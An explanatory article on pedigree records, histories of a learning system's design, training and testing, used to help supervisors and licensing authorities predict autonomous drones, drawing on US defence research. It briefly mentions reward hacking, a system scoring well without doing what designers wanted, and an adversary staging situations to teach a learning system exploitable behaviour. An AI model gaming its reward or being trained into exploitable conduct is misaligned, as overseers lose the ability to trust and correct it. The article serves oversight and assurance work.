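# Design and Training Pedigree Records for Predicting Learning Autonomous Systems

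## What is a pedigree record for a learning system, and what is it for?

A pedigree record is a maintained history of a learning system's design, training data, training process and tests, and of the changes its developers have made since. A learning system is one whose behaviour comes largely from training on data or experience, whether or not it keeps learning in use. People who oversee such a system or work beside it will eventually meet a situation that nobody tested, and the record is meant to help them predict what the system will do. The idea comes from United States defence research on how to test and license autonomous systems.

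*A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of a reconnaissance drone that plans its own flight path to a target. High wind pushes the drone off its path and degrades its estimates of its own speed, so it may hit nearby trees, buildings or utility poles. An authority might therefore license it first for light winds over flat terrain, and widen the permission later. Suppose the drone holds only this first licence, and halfway through a flight the wind rises and the route ahead crosses a line of pylons. The drone is now outside the conditions its licence covers, and flying home means flying through the same wind. The supervisor can let it continue, order it to land, or take the controls, but has to guess what the drone will do next in order to choose.

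The supervisor might learn from a pedigree record (the details here are invented) that the drone trained in strong, steady wind but never in gusts, that no training flight combined wind with obstacles, and that the developer replaced the speed estimator two months ago and retested it in calm air. These facts suggest, without proving it, that the drone may hold its course well over open ground but misjudge its clearance near the pylons, which gives the supervisor a reason to intervene before the drone reaches them.

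A pedigree record starts from a system's history, whereas an explanation of a single decision starts from one thing the system has already done or recommended. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies review of research for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, describes explainability as working in a "backward-looking manner". Such an explanation can still improve a person's expectations for next time.

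A performance score is an average over some set of tests. An announcement published by I-Connect007 about CAML, a US defence research programme on machine learning, describes a hypothetical passenger choosing between two self-driving vehicles on a rainy night. One can tell a person from an object with 90 per cent accuracy and has done so more than 1,000 times. The other is 99 per cent accurate but has done the task fewer than 100 times. The less practised vehicle still looks better on these numbers. One error in 100 trials gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for true accuracy of about 94.5 to nearly 100 per cent, while 1,000 trials at 90 per cent give roughly 88 to 92. But this comparison assumes that the 100 trials resembled the road the passenger will travel. If they all took place on one well-lit street, the score is poor evidence about an unlit lane. The passenger would need a description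 of the trials to discover this, because the score and the number of trials don't show where they took place.

An operating manual covers how to use a system and how its makers intend it to behave. It can tell readers much about how conventional machinery will behave, because engineers wrote the control rules and can print them. It tells them less about a trained drone, which follows rules that it learned in training and that nobody wrote.

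### How training produces behaviour

In a conventional autopilot, an engineer decides that if the aircraft drifts left, it should correct to the right by an amount proportional to the drift. In a trained system, the engineer instead builds a general-purpose calculation with many adjustable values, called parameters, and uses training to search for good ones. We can write the system as *a = f(s; θ)*, where *s* is the sensor readings, *a* is the resulting action, and *θ* is the full set of parameters.

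The search requires a measure of how well the system performs. Often the developer collects training data, such as thousands of correctly labeled camera images, and chooses an objective, a formula that measures how far the system's outputs are from the correct ones on average. Software then calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many times. Correct answers are hard to supply for a task like flying, so developers often use a reward instead, with points for reaching the target, a heavy penalty for a collision, and a small penalty for each second of delay. The system tries actions, and the software adjusts the parameters to make higher-scoring actions more likely. Because an untrained drone crashes constantly, much of this practice happens in simulation, using a software model of the aircraft, the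 ground and the weather. The developer may then fine-tune the system by training it further on a smaller and more specific set of data, such as a few hundred real flights over desert.

The drone's behaviour in a gust beside a pylon follows from its parameters, which follow from the data, the objective or reward, the simulator and the fine-tuning. No one specifies that behaviour at any stage, so the training history might be worth recording. If the penalty for delay was large and the simulator had no gusts, both facts affected the parameters that now control the aircraft.

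The size and kind of mark depend on generalisation, meaning how a trained system behaves on inputs it did not train on. Training constrains the parameters only through the cases it included. Suppose an aircraft flies equally well with either of two parameter settings in every simulated wind up to five metres per second. The training objective then favours neither setting, yet at twelve metres per second the aircraft may lean steadily into the wind with one and overcorrect and swing from side to side with the other. A system is usually more reliable on inputs that resemble its training data, though it can be hard to say what counts as resemblance. *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), the US Department of Defense's guidance on developmental testing, lists among the main challenges for testers that black-box components lead to "unknown performance in untested scenarios". A pedigree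 record cannot supply the missing test results, but it can show which scenarios are untested. The phrase "novel situation" refers to a situation absent from both the training and the tests.

### Fixed, updated or still learning

Some systems stop learning before they enter service, so their training history is complete at delivery. In the companion volume to their framework, Tate and colleagues describe the performance of a system without learning capability as consistent, because fixed internal parameters control it. The same is true of a system that has stopped learning. But fixed parameters do not guarantee the same action on every flight, since a drone that stores a map of places it has visited may choose a different route the second time.

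Other systems change only when the developer retrains or fine-tunes them and releases a new version. A release may change all the parameters at once, so a supervisor with two years' experience of the old version has no experience of the new one. Tate and colleagues expected such upgrades even for systems that do not learn in the field, and argued that each would require new testing and a renewed licence.

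Some systems keep learning during use. The companion volume gives the example of an autonomous aircraft whose brakes overheat on landing. The next time, with the same runway, sensor readings and orders, it might brake more gradually, use more runway, or approach at a lower airspeed. Each of these changes is sensible, but each could surprise a person who expects the aircraft to stop where it stopped last week. Tate and colleagues add that an adversary could stage situations that "teach" the system, while little is at stake, to behave in an exploitable way later. The record for such a system has to include what happened in service, so two aircraft that left the factory identical will need separate records after a month.

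Tate and colleagues use the term "learning system" only for this last group. The wider sense is more useful here, because in all three cases a supervisor faces behaviour that nobody wrote down. The cases differ in how quickly knowledge of the system goes out of date.

### Why a supervisor has to predict

The National Academies committee gives two reasons for doubting that supervisors can leave a learning system to itself or catch its errors as they happen. In 2021, it judged that AI would remain inadequate on its own in many complex and novel situations for the foreseeable future, though AI systems have become far more capable since. The second reason has held up better. Some thirty years of research show that people are poor monitors of complex automation, losing track of what it is doing and performing badly when they have to step in. Reliability can make this worse. The National Academies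 glossary includes Endsley's "automation conundrum", according to which the more reliable and robust the automation is, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over.

So the supervisor has to be ahead of the system, and three concepts from the same literature describe what this involves.

A mental model is a person's working idea of what a system can do and how it will act. The National Academies committee uses Rouse and Morris's definition, in which mental models let people describe a system's purpose and form, explain its functioning and current state, and predict its future states. Endsley defines situation awareness as perceiving elements in the environment, comprehending their meaning, and projecting their status into the near future. The drone's supervisor perceives a wind reading and a line of pylons, comprehends that the speed estimate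 is unreliable in such wind, and projects how much clearance will be left in twenty seconds. An instrument can supply the wind reading, but the supervisor needs a mental model of the drone to project the clearance, and even perfect attention to the screen will not correct a wrong model.

Trust calibration means matching reliance on a system to how dependable it is in the situation at hand. A supervisor who trusts the drone too much lets it fly into the pylons, and one who trusts it too little grounds it in a light wind it could handle. Researchers often treat calibration as necessary for good joint performance, but the National Academies committee points to conflicting results on whether it is sufficient. One reason it may not be is that knowing when the machine will fail brings little benefit if the person tends to fail on the same cases. For example, a supervisor who can't fly in gusts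 can use a warning that the drone will fail in them only to land early.

The committee therefore concludes that human-AI teams will not outperform people or AI systems working alone unless the people can understand and predict the system's behaviour, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions with its input, and control it in time. A NATO working group that the committee cites also made the ability to predict a system's behaviour a condition for meaningful human control. The committee includes predictability in its definition of transparency, "understandability and predictability of the system", which it takes from Endsley, Bolte and Jones. By this definition, a system could be opaque even if its developer published every line of code and every parameter, if the person in charge of it could not predict what it would do next.

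The National Academies committee divides transparency into a real-time display of what the system is doing and explanations of what it has done. There is good evidence for the display. The committee reviews an experiment by Mercado and colleagues in which people accepted or rejected suggestions from an intelligent agent. Information about the agent's reasoning raised correct acceptances by 11 per cent and correct rejections by 12 per cent. Adding information about its uncertainty raised correct acceptances by only a further 2 per cent, but correct rejections by a further 14 per cent. This suggests that knowing a system's limits helps supervisors, but participants saw the information on a screen during the task, so the result may not apply to a file on the system's training.

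The committee worries that it will become increasingly hard to train people to keep accurate mental models of systems that learn and change, and it reports that researchers disagree about the remedy. Some conclude that operators will have to rely more on displays, since what they learned beforehand will be out of date. Others reply that people in demanding military operations will have no attention to spare for evaluating an AI system, so they must get the information earlier, in training and pre-mission briefings, or afterwards in debriefings. A pedigree record is mostly for use before an operation. If mental models go out of date faster than anyone can revise the record, the advocates of displays are right and the record is of little use to the person on shift. The committee treats the question as open, but it notes research suggesting that a system's history should be visible to its users.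 In *Autonomous Horizons*, a presentation he gave as Chief Scientist of the US Air Force, Zacharias reproduced a Defense Science Board list on building trust that includes understanding a system's design boundaries and its "experience".

### Supervisors, testers and licensing authorities

People use the same record to answer different questions. A supervisor wants to know whether tonight's conditions are within the range the system has encountered and, if not, how it tends to go wrong. The answer has to describe the version now flying. It also has to be short, because too much transparency information had a negative effect in some studies the National Academies committee found.

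A tester has weeks to look for gaps. The absence of gusts from the simulator is a problem for the supervisor, but it helps the tester decide what to test next. A licensing authority has to decide in advance whether the evidence gives adequate assurance for a whole range of missions and conditions. Tate and colleagues stress that a licence represents a sufficient degree of assurance for the purpose, not proof of dependability beyond all doubt. The authority therefore cares whether it can trace and check each statement in the record, whereas a supervisor in mid-flight has to take the statements on trust.

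These readers do not necessarily share their files. The Institute for Defense Analyses, the research organisation where Tate and his colleagues worked, observed that US defence safety bodies acted essentially as certifiers and that their work was poorly integrated with development and other testing. A certifier could therefore learn something about the training data that the system's operator is never told.

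### Two claims that can come apart

The case for pedigree records depends on two claims. The first is that someone with the record, given enough skill and time, could forecast the system's behaviour in novel situations better than someone with only its test scores. The second is that a supervisor can use the record under working conditions to make better forecasts and decisions.

The first claim could be true and the second false. An analyst with a week and a computer might find a warning about gusts in the training logs that no supervisor would find in half a minute. To test the first claim, one would give the record to such an analyst and compare the analyst's forecasts with what the system then does. To test the second, one would give the record to working supervisors and compare them with supervisors who lack it. Asking whether they felt better informed would not be enough. The National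 Academies committee reports that explanations from automated systems can lead people to over-rely on those systems even when the explanations offer no meaningful new information, and a long, official-looking record might have the same effect. The second claim is also harder to measure because, according to the DoD guidebook, the department's models and measures of human-autonomy teaming are not yet comprehensive or mature.

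## How was a pedigree meant to help decide whether a system may operate?

Jacobs (2013), in *System To Establish Trustworthiness Of Autonomous Agent*, proposed that operators judge autonomous software much as they would judge a new colleague. Raytheon, a defence contractor, filed the document as a patent application in October 2012. Operators of remotely piloted aircraft could in principle let the software fly until something seemed wrong and then take over. Jacobs wrote that they instead flew the aircraft remotely themselves, because they had no way to tell whether the software could manage alone. He didn't think more testing during development would help much, since operators meet situations that no tester anticipated.

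People trust a colleague because of qualifications, past work and the word of others who have worked with them. Jacobs wanted a networked service that would hold the same kinds of information about software. The pedigree would cover design, construction and testing. The résumé would cover the missions the software had flown, evaluations of those missions and any qualifications gained since. Testers, developers and operators would add reviews and references for later readers to weigh. The service would also display the skills claimed for the software, certificates for those skills and the limits on the software's acceptable use. A pedigree record is broader than Jacobs's "pedigree" because it also includes later tests and changes, some of which he would have put in the résumé.

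Jacobs predicted that operators would show more "willingness to try" software with both a pedigree and a résumé than software with only one of them or neither. An experiment with four groups could test this, but he reported no results. Willingness would also be a poor measure of the records' usefulness, since accurate records showing that a drone fails in gusts should make operators less willing to fly it in gusts. A better experiment would measure whether operators are more willing to use a system when it is more likely to succeed.

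### Why the Defense Department wanted reusable evidence

The US military faced the same problem when certifying autonomous systems. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended new test techniques for autonomy, including operational training that would explicitly build trust. A working group from the services' research and test organisations then wrote the Department of Defense's *Technology Investment Strategy 2015-2018* (2015). The strategy quoted the board's remark that autonomous technology already in the field had bypassed formal testing because of the urgent demands of recent conflicts.

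The working group named four obstacles to testing. The first is the number of possible cases, or "state-space explosion". If twenty factors affect a drone's behaviour, such as wind speed, light and the height of nearby obstacles, and each can take five values, there are 5²⁰ combinations, about 95 trillion. A simulator that ran one every second would need three million years to finish. The second is unpredictable environments, which make this worse because testers cannot list every factor beforehand and some factors are people who react to what the drone does. The third is emergent behaviour, which comes from interactions, as when two drones that each avoid collisions well keep turning into each other's path. The fourth is communication between operator and machine. The group reasoned that exhaustive testing had let certifiers do without trust, so without such testing they would have to work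 out how an operator could come to trust the system.

The group denied that this meant abandoning a rigorous standard, since conventional software had never been tested exhaustively either. People had gained confidence in it through checklists and quality steps.

A programme presents its test results to a certification board, and ultimately to the official who decides whether it may proceed, with an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The working group complained that these arguments were subjective, were mostly assembled by hand, and often could not be reused by other programmes. Regulations also relied on tradition and on the past failures of similar systems, but a new kind of autonomous system may have no similar predecessors. The group therefore called for standard formats for recording results from the earliest research onwards, and for templates that would let programmes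 reuse arguments. The final operational test could then cover fewer factors, because evidence about the others would already exist.

The group also suggested that certification might come to work like case law. An autonomous system would "establish a precedent through past performance", and "training" would become a method of certification. Completing a course of training might then count for a drone somewhat as flying school counts for a pilot. A judge who follows a precedent can read the earlier judgment and check whether the facts were alike. A certifier who wants to rely on last year's approval likewise needs to know how this year's drone differs from last year's and how the new mission differs from the old ones. A pedigree record could provide this information, which a bare statement that the drone has always flown safely would lack.

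### Claim, evidence and argument

In March 2016, Tate and colleagues worked out how such a system of approval might operate. They wrote for the Air Force Research Laboratory under a project called "Pedigree-Based Training and Licensure of Autonomous Systems", though they barely use the word "pedigree" in their paper. They treat the pedigree concept as one form of evidence-based licensure, in which an authority permits a system to carry out stated missions in stated conditions based on documented evidence. They compare this to a driver's licence, which covers a car but not a bus and may take into account the applicant's age, driving course, road test and previous record.

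The evidence goes into a dependability case, which consists of a claim about how the system will behave, evidence that bears on the claim, and an argument that connects the two. The paper's example is the claim that a system will not crash into obstacles, which depends partly on a narrower claim that it can detect man-made structures in flight. Suppose the developer of the reconnaissance drone reports that it detected 490 of 500 utility poles in a test. The developer still has to argue that detecting poles at this rate is enough to avoid hitting them. Perhaps the drone can see a pole from 200 metres away and needs only 40 metres to turn, so it gets several chances to detect each pole in time. This argument fails if whatever hid a pole on the first chance, such as low sun, also hides it on the later ones.

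The 490 poles are product evidence, which comes from examining or testing the finished system. Much of a pedigree record is process evidence, which concerns how the developer made the system. Tate and colleagues expect most cases to include both. As critical systems in aviation, medicine and civil engineering grew more complex, the safety community came to consider purely process-based methods of assuring software inadequate. An authority that licensed a drone on its training history alone would be returning to such methods.

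Process evidence can still reveal things that a test score cannot. If the developer took the 500 test images from the same flights as the training images, the drone may have found the poles because it had trained on them. The score alone would not show this, but a record of where the images came from would. The pedigree record would then lower the authority's confidence in the test result, which can be as useful as raising it.

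Tate and colleagues list other evidence an authority might accept, such as mathematical proofs about the design, earlier certification of related claims, and the system's operating history in similar conditions. More tentatively, they add the developer's track record and earlier successful uses of individual modules. Their caution about modules seems right, because a route planner that worked well in one aircraft may have depended on that aircraft's sensors.

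### Scoring behaviour against a standard

Tate and colleagues want developers to produce much of this evidence with "normative oracles," built from the start of a project. These procedures score what a system did against a standard of what it ought to do. Their three parts are described loosely as "the answer key," "the grader," and "the score". The answer key does not have to contain the best action for every situation. For example, it is easy to tell that a vehicle has got stuck in rough terrain, even if it was hard to choose a good path beforehand. Developers can write oracles for a single voltage, a route planner, or the way a drone and its supervisor work together, and human experts can do the grading where no program could.

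Tate and colleagues recommend that developers keep these scores from the earliest tests onwards, which would give the record evidence of learning that a list of training data lacks. They observe that consistently appropriate responses to unforeseen situations are an important sign of true learning in human trainees. A developer could look for the same sign in a drone by noting beside each score whether the drone had met that kind of situation before. Scores from first encounters would be the most direct evidence of how the drone handles novelty. They would be hard to accumulate, because a developer who sees the drone fail in a new situation will usually train it on that situation until it passes, and later scores there would no longer come from a first encounter.

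Tate and colleagues also describe what can go wrong when engineers build an oracle into the product. On the Boeing 787, a check on whether packets of transponder data were aligned became part of a routine for handling misaligned packets. Nobody set a standard for the new routine or monitored it during testing, so the developers did not know how often packets went out of alignment or how long the system took to recover. A licensing authority that read only "alignment check included" in a record would not have known this was missing either.

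Specifying the correct result of each test is harder than running the tests. Tate and colleagues concede that requirements in current practice usually aren't complete and unambiguous enough for software to generate these specifications, called oracles. They also found little on how to combine licences for separate modules into a licence for the whole system, even in the literature on safety, the most advanced part of the field.

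### Widening and renewing the licence

The drone's first licence would cover light winds over flat terrain. The authority might then license it for heavier winds or for terrain with obstacles, but not for both at once, and general operations would come last. This order makes sense because the two hazards interact. Drifting off course does little harm over an empty field, and obstacles are easier to avoid when the drone stays on its path, so good performance against each hazard alone is weak evidence of how the drone would handle both. Flights under a narrow licence would supply evidence for a wider one, so testing would continue after the drone entered service.

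A change to the design can undo much of this work, so each upgrade brings what Tate and colleagues call a "double effort" of making the change and then renewing the licence, possibly with different limits. In *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems*, Lyons, Clark and colleagues (2017) quote the Defense Science Board's 2016 study on autonomy, which describes the design of such systems as a continuous process throughout their life. In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, a later roadmap from the Institute for Defense Analyses, Porter, Bieber and colleagues count that study among several efforts that only partly dealt with how the department would certify safety and performance.

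The companion volume to the 2016 framework has an appendix on systems that keep learning. In it, Tate and colleagues suggest measuring a baseline with learning switched off, then switching it on and exposing the system to a wide sample of situations chosen to strain it. The licence would normally limit how much the system may learn and the environments in which it may apply what it has learned. Once the system was in service, monitoring would continue and the authority would recertify it periodically. Behaviour close to the permitted limits would trigger a recall.

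For judging the learning itself, the appendix takes five criteria from earlier work by Menzies and Pecheur:

- how well the system performs on data it did not see in training
- how its performance changes as it processes more data
- whether a filter can catch inputs too anomalous to learn from
- whether its outputs stay stable
- whether an observer can make sense of its output.

A pedigree record could hold dated test results. For example, a curve of performance against experience would show an authority whether the system's performance had stabilized or was still changing quickly when testing stopped.

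The appendix also contains a disagreement about how much an authority needs to know. Nguyen and colleagues, whose work it reviews, proposed testing how autonomous software performs without examining the mechanism behind its performance. Tate and colleagues consider it essential to assess how the system decides as well as what it decides. Testers cannot sample every condition the system will meet, so the authority has to extrapolate from the tests, and for this it needs some idea of why the system passed them. If testers could sample every condition, Nguyen's approach would be enough, and the authority could largely ignore the system's history.

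In its 2015 strategy, the Department of Defense working group proposed a design that would make a component's history matter less. The uncertified component would run inside a simpler, certified monitor that hands control to a backup when the component breaks set limits. The authority could then concentrate on the monitor and the backup, and would need to know little about how the developer trained the component. This works well where engineers can write the limits down and the backup has time to act. A monitor can easily stop a drone from climbing above 100 metres, but it may be unable to save one that a gust has blown to within a metre of a power line. The authority therefore still needs to anticipate how the drone will fly in gusts.

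### Training the supervisor as part of the evidence

Most of the evidence in a dependability case is meant for the authority that decides whether the system may operate. Lyons and colleagues focus more on the person who will rely on the system. They contrast testing, which is meant to remove risk, with trust, which involves accepting some. They propose making the system transparent to verify that it deserves trust, then training the operator in varied scenarios to validate the operator's trust.

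The information to be made transparent covers the system's purpose, its grasp of the task, its reasoning, its awareness of its surroundings and its division of work with people. Designers, testers and users have different needs in each area. For the system's reasoning, the designer should be able to trace the logic behind a behaviour to the code. The tester should see that the system follows its programmed principles in a variety of settings, and the user should be able to understand why it makes errors. With a trained system, the designer would have to trace the behaviour to the training data instead.

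In the scenarios, the supervisor and the system practise together on problems that grow harder as the supervisor improves. Early on, an instructor might slow the exercise down, point out something the supervisor has missed, or ask why the system failed to do what its designers intended. The instructor helps less as the supervisor becomes more proficient. Lyons and colleagues want the exercises to include tasks the system performs badly, so the supervisor learns when to stop relying on it.

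A pedigree record could help an instructor choose these exercises. In the invented record from earlier, no training flight combined wind with obstacles, so an instructor who had read it would simulate a flight that did. The supervisor could then benefit from the record without reading it. This might be a better use of a long technical document than handing it to someone about to start a shift.

Lyons and colleagues do not report a trial of their proposal. An experiment they describe, by Robinette, Howard and Wagner, suggests that a trial would have to measure more than trust. In a virtual building, a robot guided people to a meeting room and, after an emergency began, offered to lead them to an exit. Earlier studies had found that people tended not to follow the robot if it had made navigation errors on the way to the room. An explanation or apology right after the error made no difference,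 but the same words just before people chose whether to follow the robot restored their trust completely. The timing did not make the robot any better at navigating, so people trusted it more without having better reason to. A well-timed summary of a pedigree record could have the same effect on a supervisor.

### Putting a number on a record

Tate and colleagues want a dependability case to lead to a degree of confidence that is "preferably quantifiable", but they give no formula. Bayesian statistics offers one way to combine a record with test results. Let *p* be the probability that the drone fails on a mission of the licensed kind, and assume that missions are independent. Before the tests, the authority expresses its uncertainty about *p* as a probability distribution, called a prior. A convenient choice is the Beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*), which has a mean of *a*/(*a* +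 *b*). Each failure adds one to *a* and each success adds one to *b*, so after *n* missions with *k* failures the authority's distribution becomes Beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n* − *k*).

An authority that ignores the record might start from the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), under which every failure rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After fifty missions without a failure, this becomes Beta(1, 51), and the expected failure rate is 1/52, or about 1.9 per cent. If the authority instead reads the record and judges it equivalent to a Beta(1, 99) prior, the expected failure rate is 1/100 before any test. The same fifty missions then give Beta(1, 149) and an expected rate of 1/150, or about 0.7 per cent. From the uniform prior, the drone would need 148 failure-free missions to reach this figure, so the authority has in effect counted the record as 98 additional successful missions.

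The credit also lowers the estimated failure rate when test results are poor. If the drone fails three times in fifty missions, the uniform prior gives an expected failure rate of 4/52, or 7.7 per cent. With the record, it is 4/150, or 2.7 per cent, less than half the 6 per cent that the testers observed. A favourable but mistaken reading of the record could therefore hide a serious problem.

Nobody knows what justifies the 99, because there is no agreed way to convert documents into a number of missions. One assessor might be impressed by thousands of hours of simulation and count the record as 98 missions. Another might notice the missing gusts and count it as ten, and neither could show that the other was wrong. In principle, an authority could settle the matter by checking how often many past systems with similar records failed in service. For a new kind of learning system, hardly any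 such data exists. The 2015 working group saw the same difficulty in arguing from similar systems. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems to the Systems Engineering Lifecycle*, treat results from every stage of development as possible evidence for a safety case, but they also report that no framework exists for comparing how thorough and effective the new assurance techniques are.

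Conservative Bayesian inference, a method from reliability research, addresses this objection by replacing the complete prior with a limited statement that the assessor is prepared to defend. The calculation then covers every prior consistent with that statement and returns the worst result.

For a fair comparison, we can keep one statement that the Beta(1, 99) prior implies, which is that there is a 63 per cent chance that *p* is at most 1/100. After fifty failure-free missions, the worst prior that agrees with this statement puts 63 per cent of the probability at exactly 1/100 and the other 37 per cent at about 0.033, or one failure in thirty missions. The expected failure rate is then

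(0.63 × 0.01 × 0.99⁵⁰ + 0.37 × 0.033 × 0.967⁵⁰) / (0.63 × 0.99⁵⁰ + 0.37 × 0.967⁵⁰) ≈ 0.0135,

or about 1/74. Each possible failure rate counts in proportion to its prior probability and to the chance that a drone with that rate would survive fifty missions. This is why the worst case is not a much higher rate, such as one failure in two missions. A drone that bad would almost certainly have failed during the tests.

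The result is still lower than the 1/52 from the uniform prior, so the record still helps. But it is about twice the 1/150 from the full Beta(1, 99) prior, even though both calculations assume the same probability that *p* is at most 1/100. The difference comes entirely from the shape of the Beta curve, which nobody had justified.

This caution means that, with only the one statement to work from, no number of successful missions can bring the result below 1/100, because in the worst case the drone is never better than that. After a hundred failure-free missions, even the uniform prior gives a lower figure. The assessor also still has to defend the 63 per cent. The reply narrows the objection to a single number without fully answering it, although a single number is easier to challenge and to check against experience than a whole curve.

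Like the self-driving vehicles' accuracy scores, all of these figures depend on how closely the test missions resemble the missions the licence will cover. The record may be more useful for showing what the tests covered than as a source of extra credit. If it shows that the wind stayed light on all fifty missions, the authority can conclude that the system wasn't tested in gusts, without deciding how many test missions the record should count as.

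### What current test guidance has kept

The Department of Defense now has test guidance written specifically for AI. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024, assigns responsibilities and sets procedures for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) followed in February, and there is a separate 2025 guidebook for autonomous systems.

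The premise of the 2015 strategy has lasted. On its web page, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* office says that many AI components are challenging to test comprehensively and that the methods and tools for assessing them are still emerging. Other evidence, including evidence about design and training, could therefore supplement test scores if developers give testers access to it.

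But guidance on testing covers less than a licensing scheme. The 2015 working group had already pointed out that test results alone do not authorize a system to operate. Even if testers gathered every kind of evidence that Tate and colleagues recommend, someone would still have to decide which missions the evidence justifies, in what conditions, and when a change to the system should end the permission.

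## What would the record have to contain?

A fact belongs in the pedigree record if a different entry would lead a careful reader to expect different behaviour from the system. Thousands of facts that a developer could record, such as the serial numbers of the computers that ran the training, would not help anyone predict behaviour. At least ten fields meet the test.

### The fields and the predictions they support

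The entry on intended use and assumptions shows which situations the developer had reason to prepare for. The assumptions are often more informative than the use. Suppose the developer of a reconnaissance drone assumed that a supervisor would always answer the drone's requests for help within five seconds. A supervisor who loses the radio link can then expect that the drone may hover while it waits for an answer and run down its battery.

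Architecture, sensors and action limits support the firmest predictions because those predictions hold regardless of training. A drone with only a daylight camera can't find a vehicle by its heat. One with a top airspeed of 12 metres per second will move backwards at 2 metres per second in a headwind of 14, whatever its software commands. If the architecture gives the drone's network only the latest camera frame, the network has no record of earlier frames, so the drone may turn back towards a pole that has just left its view.

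The objective or reward helps readers predict how the system will trade one aim against another. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of traffic models, which suggest different routes depending on whether the software minimises travel time or fuel. Suppose the drone's developer awarded 100 points for photographing the target and deducted 500 for a collision and 1 for each second of flight. A drone that collides would score about 600 points less than one that succeeds, because it also loses the photograph. Suppose too that the direct route passes through a gap between two buildings, and a safe detour takes 60 seconds longer. The detour would lose 60 points, so a drone that maximised its expected reward would take the gap whenever the chance of a collision there was below 60/600, or about 10 per cent.

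Few supervisors would guess this from a statement that the developer "penalised collisions heavily". Training rarely finds the exact maximum, so the calculation shows a tendency, not what the drone will do on a given flight. It is still a good reason to plan routes without narrow gaps. Gilbert and colleagues also want developers to list the measures they monitor but leave out of the reward, and any known cases of reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted.

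For the training data, the record would have to state where the data came from, how it was selected and labelled, and what is missing from it. If a developer discarded every flight that ended early, the drone would have trained on few recoveries from trouble, and a supervisor should expect it to recover badly. Labelling can leave a more specific weakness. If the labellers marked utility poles but skipped the thin wires between them, the drone may steer away from the poles and into the wires.

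Someone has to write these entries while the work is going on. *MT-Adapted Datasheets for Datasets* (2020) adapts a standard questionnaire for experts who describe other people's datasets. These experts rarely know much about how the builders collected and processed the data. Collection and processing also had the least complete documentation in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025).

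The simulator needs its own entry. Gilbert and colleagues ask for exhaustive details, including the underlying model and the ranges of its parameters. Developers often vary wind, weight and lighting at random during training to prepare the system for real conditions. A supervisor can compare tonight's conditions with the recorded ranges. Anything the simulator held constant is a greater concern. If every simulated battery delivered its full rated charge, the drone may set out in freezing weather on a flight it can't finish.

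The order of the training stages matters because later training can weaken earlier skills. Suppose a drone practised avoiding obstacles in its first stage and flew only over open desert in its last. The supervisor should have less confidence in its obstacle avoidance unless someone retested that skill after the desert flights.

Developers sometimes improve a system with human feedback. They ask people to compare pairs of its actions, then train it towards the preferred ones. The record should include who these people were, what instructions they received and what they could see. If pilots ranked video clips by how smooth the flight looked, the supervisor can expect smooth flying, perhaps even where a sudden turn would be safer.

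Many developers start by adapting an existing trained model, called the parent model. The drone may inherit the parent's weaknesses, and so may other drones with the same parent. A supervisor who sends one of them to check what the first drone saw may therefore get less independent confirmation than it seems. Synthetic data, which is generated by a program, can introduce errors of its own. If the program always drew utility poles upright, the drone may miss a leaning one.

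Test results are the most direct evidence, and failures are the most useful results. Two drones might each fail on 2 per cent of flights, one by stopping in mid-air, which gives its supervisor time to take over, and the other by flying into a building. The record should therefore describe each failure and its circumstances. It should also list the tests that the developer planned but never ran.

The last field, changes since release, determines how far the other nine still apply. Each test result needs the version number of the software that produced it. Gilbert and colleagues point out that a system's external interface can stay the same while the trained model behind it changes, so a supervisor may see no sign of an update.

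Some of these fields support stronger predictions than others. An action limit can rule out a behaviour, while a reward or a set of human preferences suggests which way the system will err. A gap in the training data is weaker evidence, because the drone may still perform well in situations that were absent from its training. The gap mainly removes a reason for confidence, and an analyst has to combine it with other fields to say what might go wrong.

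### What the existing formats cover

Developers already have several formats for documenting AI systems, though nobody designed them to help a supervisor predict a drone's next move. Gebru and colleagues proposed one of the earliest in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). In a datasheet, a dataset's creators answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and processed the data, what it is suitable for, and how they will distribute and maintain it. Gebru and colleagues advised creators to read all the questions before collecting any data and to answer each one at the relevant stage. They did not intend the questions as a checklist.

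The same seven groups of questions remain in use. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) treats them as the existing standard and notes that the maintenance questions do not specifically cover security. A datasheet has a larger gap as a pedigree record because it describes data, and two drones trained on the same data with different rewards could behave differently. A drone that practises in a simulator also generates new data with every action, which a description of a fixed dataset would miss.

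A model card is a short document that describes a trained model's intended use, training and evaluation data, performance and limitations. Mitchell and colleagues introduced model cards in 2019. They wanted developers to report performance separately for each relevant condition, so a drone's card could give one detection rate for noon and another for low sun. Model cards are now common on public model repositories. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which includes the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies, says developers may use them to document how they trained a model.

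Gilbert and colleagues doubt that a series of model cards would be enough for a system that keeps changing. A card does not record why the designers chose a learning method, what they expected from it, or what evidence would make them reconsider. If the designers recorded that they expected the drone to slow down near obstacles and it speeds up, the supervisor has an early sign that something is wrong. A card also usually covers one model, whereas a drone may combine several models with sensors and conventional software.

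IBM researchers proposed FactSheets at about the same time, modelling them on the declarations of conformity that manufacturers issue for their products. A FactSheet covers a whole AI service, including its purpose, performance, safety, security and provenance. IBM later developed a method for producing FactSheets for different readers from one collection of facts, and it now sells software that gathers such facts during development. This is close to what a pedigree record needs, but each organisation chooses its own fields, so one company's FactSheet may describe the simulator in detail while another's may leave it out.

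Reward Reports, the format that Gilbert and colleagues propose, come closest to the ten fields. They have six sections:

- basic details of the system
- what it optimises and why
- the people and institutions it affects
- technical implementation
- evaluation
- maintenance.

The implementation section covers the reward, the environment, how often the developer retrains the system, and the data used for retraining. The evaluation section requires the developer to judge how far the test results support conclusions about the system in use. The maintenance section sets a date for the next review, lists events that should trigger an earlier one, and includes a changelog.

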